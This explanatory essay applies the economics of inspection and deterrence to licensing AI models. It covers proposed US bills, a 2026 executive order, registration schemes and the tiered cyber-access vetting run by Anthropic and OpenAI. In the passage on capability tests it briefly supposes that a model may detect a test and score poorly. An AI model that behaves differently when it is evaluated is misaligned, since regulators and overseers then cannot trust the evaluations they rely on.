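A driver who could save $5 by not paying for parking, but who risks a $50 fine, will pay if the chance of a fine is at least 10%. For simplicity, this assumes that the driver considers a 10% chance of losing $50 exactly as bad as a certain loss of $5, though many people don't.

### A simple inspection game

The chance of being caught depends on how often an inspector looks, which depends in turn on how many violations there are to find. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing and environmental monitoring. Von Stengel (2014) adds fare evasion and homeland security.

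The simplest game has one inspector and one operator, who choose without seeing each other's choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Operator's gain from a violation | $2,000 |
| *F* | Penalty if the inspector finds the violation | $20,000 |
| *d* | Chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there | Varies |
| *k* | Cost of an inspection | $500 |
| *B* | Value to the inspector of catching a violation | $10,000 |
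| *p* | Inspection rate: the chance that the inspector inspects | To be found |
| *v* | Violation rate: the chance that the operator breaks the rule | To be found |

An operator who obeys the rule gets nothing. One who breaks it gains *g* but pays *F* if the inspector comes and finds the violation, which happens with probability *pd*, so the operator's average payoff is *g* − *pdF*. An inspector who stays in the office also gets nothing. One who goes out spends *k* and has a probability *vd* of catching a violation, which is worth *B* to the inspector, for an average payoff of *vdB* − *k*.

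Suppose that inspections are good enough to be worth making. If the inspector always came, the operator would obey, and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the inspector therefore stopped coming, the operator would start breaking the rule. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to be unpredictable, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. For the operator this means *g* − *pdF* = 0, and for the inspector *vdB* − *k* = 0. Rearranging gives

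*p* = *g*/(*dF*) and *v* = *k*/(*dB*).

Raising the penalty, *F*, lets the inspector make fewer visits, but the operator breaks the rule as often as before. This changes if the inspector's employer keeps the fines, because *B* then rises with *F*.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses one such case, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus found that the rate of checks was roughly what the theory recommends. He suspected that habitual fare dodgers recognised and avoided the inspectors.

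An inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate slightly above *g*/(*dF*) and sticking to it. The operator's best choice is then to obey every time. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this approach leadership. The inspector needs some discipline to keep paying for visits that find almost nothing, especially as a finance ministry may well question the spending.

### When inspectors can't recognise a violation

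Suppose an operator saves $2,000 by running an AI model without a licence, and the penalty is $20,000. The outcome depends on *d*:

| Chance that an inspection finds the violation (*d*) | Expected penalty if inspected (*dF*) | Inspection rate needed, *g*/(*dF*) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | $4,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | $1,000 | 200% | 100% |

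Suppose a violation earns an operator $2,000 and the fine is $20,000. If inspections catch every violation, inspecting one operator in ten is enough to offset the gain. If they catch only 5% of violations, the required inspection rate is 200%, so even inspecting every operator would not be enough, because each violator would expect to pay only $1,000.

Inspecting everyone three times would be enough if each visit had an independent 5% chance of detecting a violation, because the combined chance would be about 14%. This would take thirty times as many inspections as when *d* is 100%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. An inspector who can't read an encrypted disk on the first visit will have the same trouble on the second.

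This is a serious problem for AI. If inspectors can't tell a forbidden model from a permitted one on the same machine, hiring twice as many of them will double the cost of inspection but deter few additional violations. The money would be better spent on raising *d*. Remote ID does this for drones, and chips that sign a statement of what they are running might do it in data centres.

Inspectors can't raise *d* simply by accusing more people. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of* (2008), explains that punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because it reduces the advantage of obeying. If *a* is the chance that an inspection wrongly condemns an operator who has obeyed, the threat works only if *p*(*d* − *a*)*F* ≥ *g*. With *d* at 50% and *a* at 10%, the inspector in the example must visit 25% of operators instead of 20%. An inspector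 who accuses people at random deters nobody, since *a* then equals *d*.

The game also assumes that the inspector knows whom to visit. Someone who never applied for a licence may not be on any list, and *p* is then close to zero for that person, no matter how often the inspector visits licence holders.

### The limits of larger penalties

If inspections are expensive or poor, a government can try to compensate with a larger *F*. Becker pointed out that if people cared only about the average result, a government could get the same deterrence for less money by catching hardly anyone and punishing those few very severely. In the example with *d* at 5%, a penalty of $40,000 would be enough if the inspector visited every operator, but it would have to be $400,000 if the inspector visited only a tenth of them.

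Most people can't pay a $400,000 fine. A student with $5,000 in savings has no more to lose from it than from a $40,000 one. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) therefore suggest treating a person's entire wealth as the largest possible fine. Confiscating the gain as well makes little difference. Avenhaus analyses an arms treaty in which a state that is caught loses what it gained. If everyone is inspected, applying his condition to the AI example lowers the detection rate needed only from 10% to about 9%.

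Governments can imprison people who have no money, but Polinsky and Shavell note that each extra year in prison may deter less than the one before. Much of the stigma comes from going to prison at all, and people who care little about the distant future won't fear ten years much more than nine. Very high penalties for lesser offences also remove a reason not to commit worse ones. If kidnapping carried the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper would have less reason to spare the victim. A person who already faced 20 years for running an unlicensed model would risk little more by using it to attack a hospital.

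No value of *F* deters people who don't fear punishment, perhaps because they expect to die in the attack or live in a country that won't extradite them.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught. Judges had long believed this, and Becker showed that if offenders calculate as his theory assumes, they must like risk. They would prefer a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to a 10% chance of losing $10,000.

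*Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was an imminent, short stay in jail. In California, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. Nagin calls that effect moderate, and the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Much tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies found no clear fall in offending when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment.

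Changes in policing had more consistent effects. When terrorism alerts brought roughly 50% more police to the area around the National Mall in Washington, crime there fell. In Minneapolis, researchers arranged for patrols to double at some of the city's worst spots for crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He thinks the police deter crime mostly by being visible before it happens, rather than by catching the criminal afterwards.

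In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud, which a passing officer wouldn't have noticed, were less affected. Running a forbidden AI model in a spare room is much more like fraud than robbery. The policing studies give good reason to raise the chance of being caught where the authorities can, but they offer little evidence on how to do that for violations that happen out of sight.

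People also act on the risk of punishment they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have studied much less than the other two. A few well-publicised early cases might therefore help an AI regulator deter violations more than a higher maximum fine would, though violators would presumably learn in time if the real risk was low.

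### Careless and malicious operators

When inspectors can't see violations directly, a government can still find or deter them through other people and incentives. How well these substitutes work depends on the operator.

A careless operator wants to do something ordinary and breaks the rule out of ignorance, laziness or thrift. For example, a small firm might run a powerful model for customer service and never get round to applying for the licence. It gains little from the violation and would lose a lot if caught. A malicious operator intends serious harm, such as shutting down a power grid. For such a person, *g* may exceed any fine, and the penalty for lacking a licence hardly matters, as with a hostile drone flyer. The authorities can't rely on deterring malicious operators, so they have to stop them or find them in time.

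### Gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For instance, accountants can refuse to approve false accounts, and gun dealers can refuse to sell to someone who fails a background check. For AI, the obvious gatekeepers are the companies that host models and those that rent out computers.

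A gatekeeper can stop someone who isn't afraid of punishment by refusing to serve them. Gatekeepers are also easier to inspect than their customers. A regulator may be unable to inspect ten million users but can audit twenty companies, each with an office, records and money to lose.

Kraakman (1998), in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, stresses that when misconduct is intentional, the result depends largely on whether wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. A terrorist refused by nine hosts out of ten can still use the tenth. Careless customers are less persistent than malicious ones, and will probably use whichever service is most convenient and complete any paperwork it requires.

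Gatekeepers also need a reason to monitor their customers. A host that is liable whenever a customer causes harm may prefer to keep no logs, because anything it discovers could be used as evidence against it. Kraakman describes this problem, which the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified in companies liable for their employees' crimes. One remedy is to punish the company only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor its employees. A host under the same rule would benefit from keeping good logs, though the regulator would have to define "reasonable".

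*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability for corporate wrongdoing is very hard to justify, because it must deter wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the individual or the firm directly. That objection is fair where the authorities can find the wrongdoer, but it is much weaker where the wrongdoer is an anonymous customer in another country, whom they can't easily punish.

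### Self-reports, informants and deposits

Kaplow and Shavell show that a government can get violators to report themselves by charging everyone who confesses a fine equal to, or slightly below, the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet. In the example with perfect inspections and a 10% inspection rate, that fine is $2,000. Violators can expect to lose nothing by confessing, the incentive to obey stays about the same, and inspectors no longer have to look for those who have confessed.

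Violators will confess only if the reduced penalty is no higher than the penalty they expect for staying silent. With *d* at 5% and every operator inspected, that expected penalty is just $1,000, so a violator who confesses and pays that much is still $1,000 ahead. Self-reporting suits careless firms that discover their own mistake and want to correct it, but someone planning an attack won't report it.

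Rewards for informants can raise the chance of detection without any inspector. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three people, which is enough to deter the operator in the example, and 64% with twenty. A reward that raises each person's chance of reporting increases the total further, but it may also attract false accusations, which have the same bad effect as mistaken inspections. Rewards could work well inside companies, including against a malicious employee whose colleagues notice something. They fail against someone who acts alone and can fail against a committed group. The chemist who led Aum Shinrikyo's production of sarin had helpers who knew about it, and the attack still took place.

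A government can deal with operators who couldn't pay a fine by collecting the money first. If operators had to deposit $40,000 before getting a licence, even the inspector who finds only 5% of violations could deter them by visiting every operator, since each violator would expect to lose $2,000. Compulsory insurance also makes money available for victims, and an insurer can demand precautions or charge careless customers more. But if the insurer can't see how a customer runs a model, the customer may take less care because someone else will pay.

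Deposits and insurance requirements affect only operators who apply for a licence. A malicious operator can avoid both by not applying, and a high deposit might lead some careless operators to stay unlicensed too.

### Regulation or liability

A government could also rely on liability for harm instead of setting rules in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors.

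One factor is who understands the risk better. If the people carrying out an activity know more than the regulator, liability lets them use that knowledge to choose precautions, while a regulator may impose the wrong ones. The developer of a new AI model probably knows more than the regulator, but someone who downloads the model may know far less than a government institute that has tested it.

Shavell also asks whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, and whether they would face a lawsuit at all. Liability does little to deter a person with few assets, and even less to deter someone the victims can't identify. Both problems are severe for the worst uses of AI, since the damage could far exceed anyone's means and a competent hacker may never be found.

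Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong, whereas a licensing office has to process every applicant. This difference matters a lot if millions of people use the models harmlessly.

Advance regulation is better than liability when the possible harm far exceeds what the responsible person owns, or when that person would probably escape a lawsuit, as long as the regulator knows enough to set sensible rules. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally best, because each partly fills the other's gaps.

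Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to act before the harm, using the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. Suppose the tank has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million spill. A government can deter the company with a $100,000 penalty for the bad tank, or with a $10 million penalty if it leaks. A company worth $1 million can pay only the smaller sum. But the smaller penalty depends on inspectors being able to see the tank. If they can't see the dangerous act, they may have to wait for the harm, which is usually easier to notice. A hospital will notice that its computers have stopped working, although it may not know who was responsible or whether they used an AI model.

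Liability gives careless companies with money a strong reason to take precautions, and a licence can cover the cases in which the damage would bankrupt them. A malicious operator has already accepted the risk of prison, so the threat of a lawsuit adds almost no deterrence. Shavell's reasoning supports advance regulation in such cases, but that works best on developers and hosts, whom a regulator can find. An operator who secretly runs a downloaded model on a private computer is hard for either a plaintiff or a licensing inspector to find.

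## Proposals and laws for licensing AI

Most proposals for licensing AI start with the developers of the largest models, because a regulator can find them. Others would have the regulator record models without assessing them, or license the people who use them. No American statute yet requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, but some bills before Congress in December 2026 would require it.

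### Licences for developers

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development. The requirement would at first apply to models trained with a very large amount of computation. It would cover models that could turn out to be dangerous as well as those that already have, because a regulator has to decide before anyone knows what a new model can do.

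They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, which they thought other laws should deal with. A licence for general-purpose models wouldn't cover a drug-discovery system, for example. When researchers told one to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons.

Developers would have to assess each model's risks, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards to match the results, and repeat the assessment if they learned something new after release. Later standards might also bar large jumps in ability from one model to the next. A supervisory authority could punish violations, but refusing a licence might hurt a company more, since it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it couldn't sell.

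*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme based on the FAA's process for certifying types of aircraft. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation first applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. The company may deploy the model only if it passes, and only under the conditions listed on a card that the regulator issues.

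*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by citing its safety record, which at the time was two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but the airliner's design didn't cause it. A bigger problem is that engineers know roughly what loads a wing must bear, but there is no agreed list of what a safe AI model must do. *Certified Safe* names five main obstacles to the scheme, including writing that list and finding experiments to test each item. Another is that a company might quietly use an unapproved model internally.

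*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposed separate licences for operating large computing facilities, for training models above a threshold, and for new applications that greatly extend what an approved model can do. The regulator would set the thresholds. The third licence would cover developers who make a model much more capable after training, which a single licence for the training run would miss. However, the regulator would have to judge three kinds of licence request.

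### Registration first

Governments may not know enough yet to set sensible licence conditions. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, therefore argues for registering frontier models before deciding how to regulate them. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed this in July 2023, with a threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that level because governments knew least about models beyond it, not because they thought danger began there.

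Under one proposal, a developer would tell the government how much computation and data went into a model, where the data came from, how many weights the model has, how the developer tested it, and what the developer knows about its abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, and could penalise a developer for leaving things out or lying.

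Business customers would also have to check that a model was registered, just as employers must check that a new recruit may work in the country. A foreign developer that ignored the registry would then lose its law-abiding customers. If officials discovered a serious danger in a model, they could suspend its registration, and customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration each time a customer sends it a request.

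A registration that the government can suspend for safety reasons already works partly like a licence. Any developer can register at first, but the government can later decide who may continue. This order is sensible if officials learn quickly from what developers tell them, but less so if a disaster is the first sign that a model is dangerous.

The off-switch also depends on customers checking the models they use. Hadfield leaves open whether a company should have to check a model that it downloads and runs for its own business, noting that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That reason is much weaker now that a downloadable Chinese model matches one of Anthropic's best at hacking. A private person with a downloaded copy isn't a business customer and could keep using it after a suspension.

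China has gone further. According to Hadfield, it already registers algorithms and chatbots, and a 2024 draft standard for licensing models there would require a model to answer a set share of a bank of questions "correctly". Officials can easily score such a test, but a model that passes could still help somebody break into a hospital's computers.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 follows a similar order to Hadfield's approach. Officials would first test advanced systems for risks such as self-replication and use as weapons, then use the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements to Congress.

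### How a trigger works and why it dates

A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup>, but below the 10<sup>26</sup> in the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

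A developer can calculate *C* before training begins, so the regulator knows early whom to watch. Checking the figure afterwards is harder. An inspector can get *N* by counting the finished weights, but needs the developer's records to find out how much data it used.

The bigger difficulty is that developers need less and less computation to train a model with a given ability. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used to train models grew more than fourfold a year after 2017, and that algorithms improved at a similar pace. If, more cautiously, the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability halves each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>26</sup> in a year and 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would then miss models with that ability after about a year. It would also catch more and more large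 models that are no longer unusual.

The FRONTIER Act's July text deals with only half of this problem. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The threshold must be reviewed at least every two years, and the official must take better algorithms into account, though these are mostly a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold spares companies whose models have become ordinary, but Congress would have to change the law to cover a small, efficient and dangerous model.

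The bill counts computation spent on later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But if a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, the bill doesn't expressly count the computation that went into the stronger model. A company that copies abilities this way may need far less computation than the company that first developed them.

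A capability test measures the danger more directly. If a model can break into a protected network, it doesn't matter how efficiently its developer trained it. But the tester needs access to the model, and usually gets it only after training is finished, when the weights already exist and can be stolen. A good score proves that the model has the ability, but a poor one may only mean that the tester gave it the wrong tools or instructions, or that the model detected the test.

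A practical scheme would probably use a computation threshold as a simple first filter and test the models that exceed it. It would also need a way to cover smaller models that perform surprisingly well.

### The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409

The American government currently uses a capability trigger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order told officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

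Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to train a model to do well or badly on them, but it also means a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered.

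None of this is compulsory. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing these models. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part.

Some observers think the government already licenses models in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. A company may well hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has other powers over it, such as the export controls it used on an Anthropic model in June 2026. If so, developers bear the burdens of a licence without the guaranteed protections that a law can provide, such as set conditions for approval, a deadline for the decision and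 a right of appeal.

The order deals with users only through criminal law. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Breaking into computers was already a crime, and prosecutors still have to find the people who do it.

### The bills in Congress

Pressure for binding rules grew over the summer of 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government, not companies. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

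By early December there were four notable proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare three, and Cappelletti (2026) describes the fourth in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

| Proposal | Would a developer need permission? | Main power or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes, before releasing an advanced model | Government can block dangerous models |
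| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | No general approval, but models must meet government safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block release; civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | No, and no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
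| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, before deploying an advanced system, after a pause in development | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, is the clearest example of a licence among the first three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve a model before it could be released, relying on independent organisations to test it. If the regulator didn't act, the model could not be released.

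Under a power to block, by contrast, the company can go ahead if officials are slow or uncertain. Much more therefore depends on how quickly officials can recognise a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in this respect because government staff working inside AI companies would test models before deployment, including deployment within the company. They might therefore learn of a danger before the public could use the model.

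The SAFE draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models grow more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force, by which time the models they were written for could be long out of date.

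The July text of the FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that check AI developers, rather than the developers themselves. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing risk. A licensed organisation loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be too risky, unless it spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives the organisation a good reason to report any problems it finds.

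Under that text, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which broadly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about both the benefits and the risk.

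*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version a "visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. That version was trimmed from an earlier bill that LawAI had said Congress should not pass. LawAI thought, however, that a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. The current FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals all leave stronger state laws in place.

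The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Other advanced systems would need a licence from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

In all these accounts the duties fall on developers and those who check them. None describes a licence for ordinary users.

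### Is licensing feasible?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. They said the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling, so eventually more people will be able to build one than a government can police. They also feared that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect many products at once. Instead of licensing, they favoured strengthening the things that attackers target.

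Supporters reply that the best models have become more expensive to train. *Certified Safe* puts the largest training investment at $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024. Few companies can afford that, so a regulator can watch them all.

Each side is right about some models, because a licence can cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but probably not the twentieth. The main benefit is the time in between, when defenders can use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Downloadable models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so this period is short, and there is none if a developer outside the licensing country publishes first. A few months could still be valuable for fixing a web server, but would help much less in preparing a country for a new biological weapon.

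### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has objected that licences protect the companies that already have them. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with the application while a new competitor waits. His objection is reasonable, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported approval rules in 2023.

A high threshold partly answers this objection. In the FRONTIER Act's July text, a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or begun training, a model above the computing threshold. Over the previous three years, it and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Most start-ups are far below these levels. But the few that could challenge the leading companies would reach them just as they became serious competitors, so the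 regulator would still need to decide applications quickly.

### Could a regulator do the work?

Neel Guha and colleagues argue that regulators lack the technical expertise to run a licensing system, and that there is too little agreement on how to measure the risks they would judge. Experience elsewhere in the American government gives some support to this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents to report.

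The institute also examined a framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. The same weakness lets some ineligible Americans buy guns when a background check runs late.

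Drug regulators once had a similar problem. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave officials only 60 days to refuse. It extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster. Lawmakers would face the same choice about how long an AI regulator can take to review a model, but six months is a large part of the time a model stays in use.

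To address the shortage of expertise, Hadfield proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private companies to work out the technical rules. AI developers would choose one of these companies and follow its rules. The companies could attract better-paid specialists, but developers might choose the most lenient company, so the government would still need enough experts to notice if this happened.

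### Companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments should regulate frontier AI companies instead of individual models. They argued that many of the risks come from a company's overall conduct, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally, and that thresholds for models become outdated too quickly. Under their proposal, something like a company's annual spending on AI research and development would determine whether it is regulated.

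The break-in at Hugging Face supports the case for regulating AI companies, since a rule about how a company conducts its tests would have applied even to the unreleased model involved. A regulator can also find a company's spending in its accounts more easily than it can detect a dangerous ability in a model.

A small company that builds on somebody else's published weights would escape such a rule, however capable the resulting system. A rich company might also escape it if lawmakers choose the wrong measure. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a large developer must meet both the spending and the revenue thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing wouldn't count as one. Spending alone would be a better test.

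### Licensing the user or the activity

An "AI driver's licence" would apply to the person instructing the AI. To use a sufficiently capable model, they would have to prove their identity and pass a test, and they could lose access for misusing it. Toh and Jain similarly propose reserving the most capable systems for vetted organisations.

A driving test makes roads safer mainly because most dangerous drivers are careless or incompetent. A test for AI users might teach a careless office worker not to give a model unsupervised access to the company's accounts, but a competent criminal would pass. Screening out criminals requires closer vetting, so a user licence makes sense only for a small group of models or tasks.

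Governments could also license what people do with AI, whichever model they use. Britain already regulates much of finance this way. A business that gives investment advice or arranges deals generally needs authorisation, and operating without it is a crime. In November 2026 the British financial regulator warned that some builders of financial AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also need authorisation.

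This kind of licence needs no computing threshold and doesn't become outdated when models improve. The regulator can also see more of the activity, because a financial business has to find customers and move their money. Hadfield points out that governments could easily oversee most AI before 2022 for much the same reason, since identifiable companies built it into particular products such as medical devices.

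General-purpose models are harder to license by activity because people can use them for almost anything. Hadfield compares them to electricity, which governments regulate along with the appliances that run on it. Licensing by activity also does little to prevent the worst uses. Nobody can get a licence to shut down a hospital or release a disease, so someone planning to do either won't apply for one. The chance to stop them comes earlier, when they ask for access to a model that could help them.

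## Checking who uses a model hosted by a company

Anthropic and OpenAI, which host some of the most capable models, already vet people who want to use these models for security work that could be dangerous if misused. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work and accept conditions, and the company can later withdraw their access. This is the closest existing equivalent to an operator's licence for AI, though it isn't strictly a licence, because a company grants it by contract and no licensing law requires it. The host can enforce its decisions directly, because its filters still apply to users without approval.

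### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked most hacking work, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Newer versions have followed the same pattern. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos through a three-tier programme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

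| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Breaking into systems with permission, writing code that exploits flaws | Testing critical systems such as power grids, researching the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
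| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic mostly checks the identity of applicants for Defense Access. An individual needs a physical document such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the work they want to do. The organisation must state that its staff sign in with more than a password, and that at least every seven days it replaces the keys its software uses to reach the model. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require sign-in methods that resist fake login pages, and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

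A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A company with its own team must document its security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that the team is skilled. A specialist testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as an official accreditation or a recent credit in a public catalogue for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a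 LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Specialized Access is for the few teams whose work the second tier, Red Team Access, still blocks. They must show that they have authority to test systems such as flight software or transfers between banks, and list what they can't do with the second tier. Running a power station doesn't qualify a company by itself. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government", though its guide doesn't specify whether officials can veto an applicant. The government therefore has some part in deciding who gets the fewest restrictions, although no statute sets the conditions.

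In the upper two tiers, an organisation may give access only to members of the team it named in its application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it. Members of the programme must normally let Anthropic keep records of their requests so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. It can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

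The approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately agrees to let it work for customers. With that agreement, a testing firm may use Claude and give its customer a finished report, but the customer can't send the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a particular product, such as a fix for a flaw. A hospital can therefore benefit from Mythos without anyone vetting its whole IT department.

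### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs, and is open to individuals. Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and is open only to businesses OpenAI has approved. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

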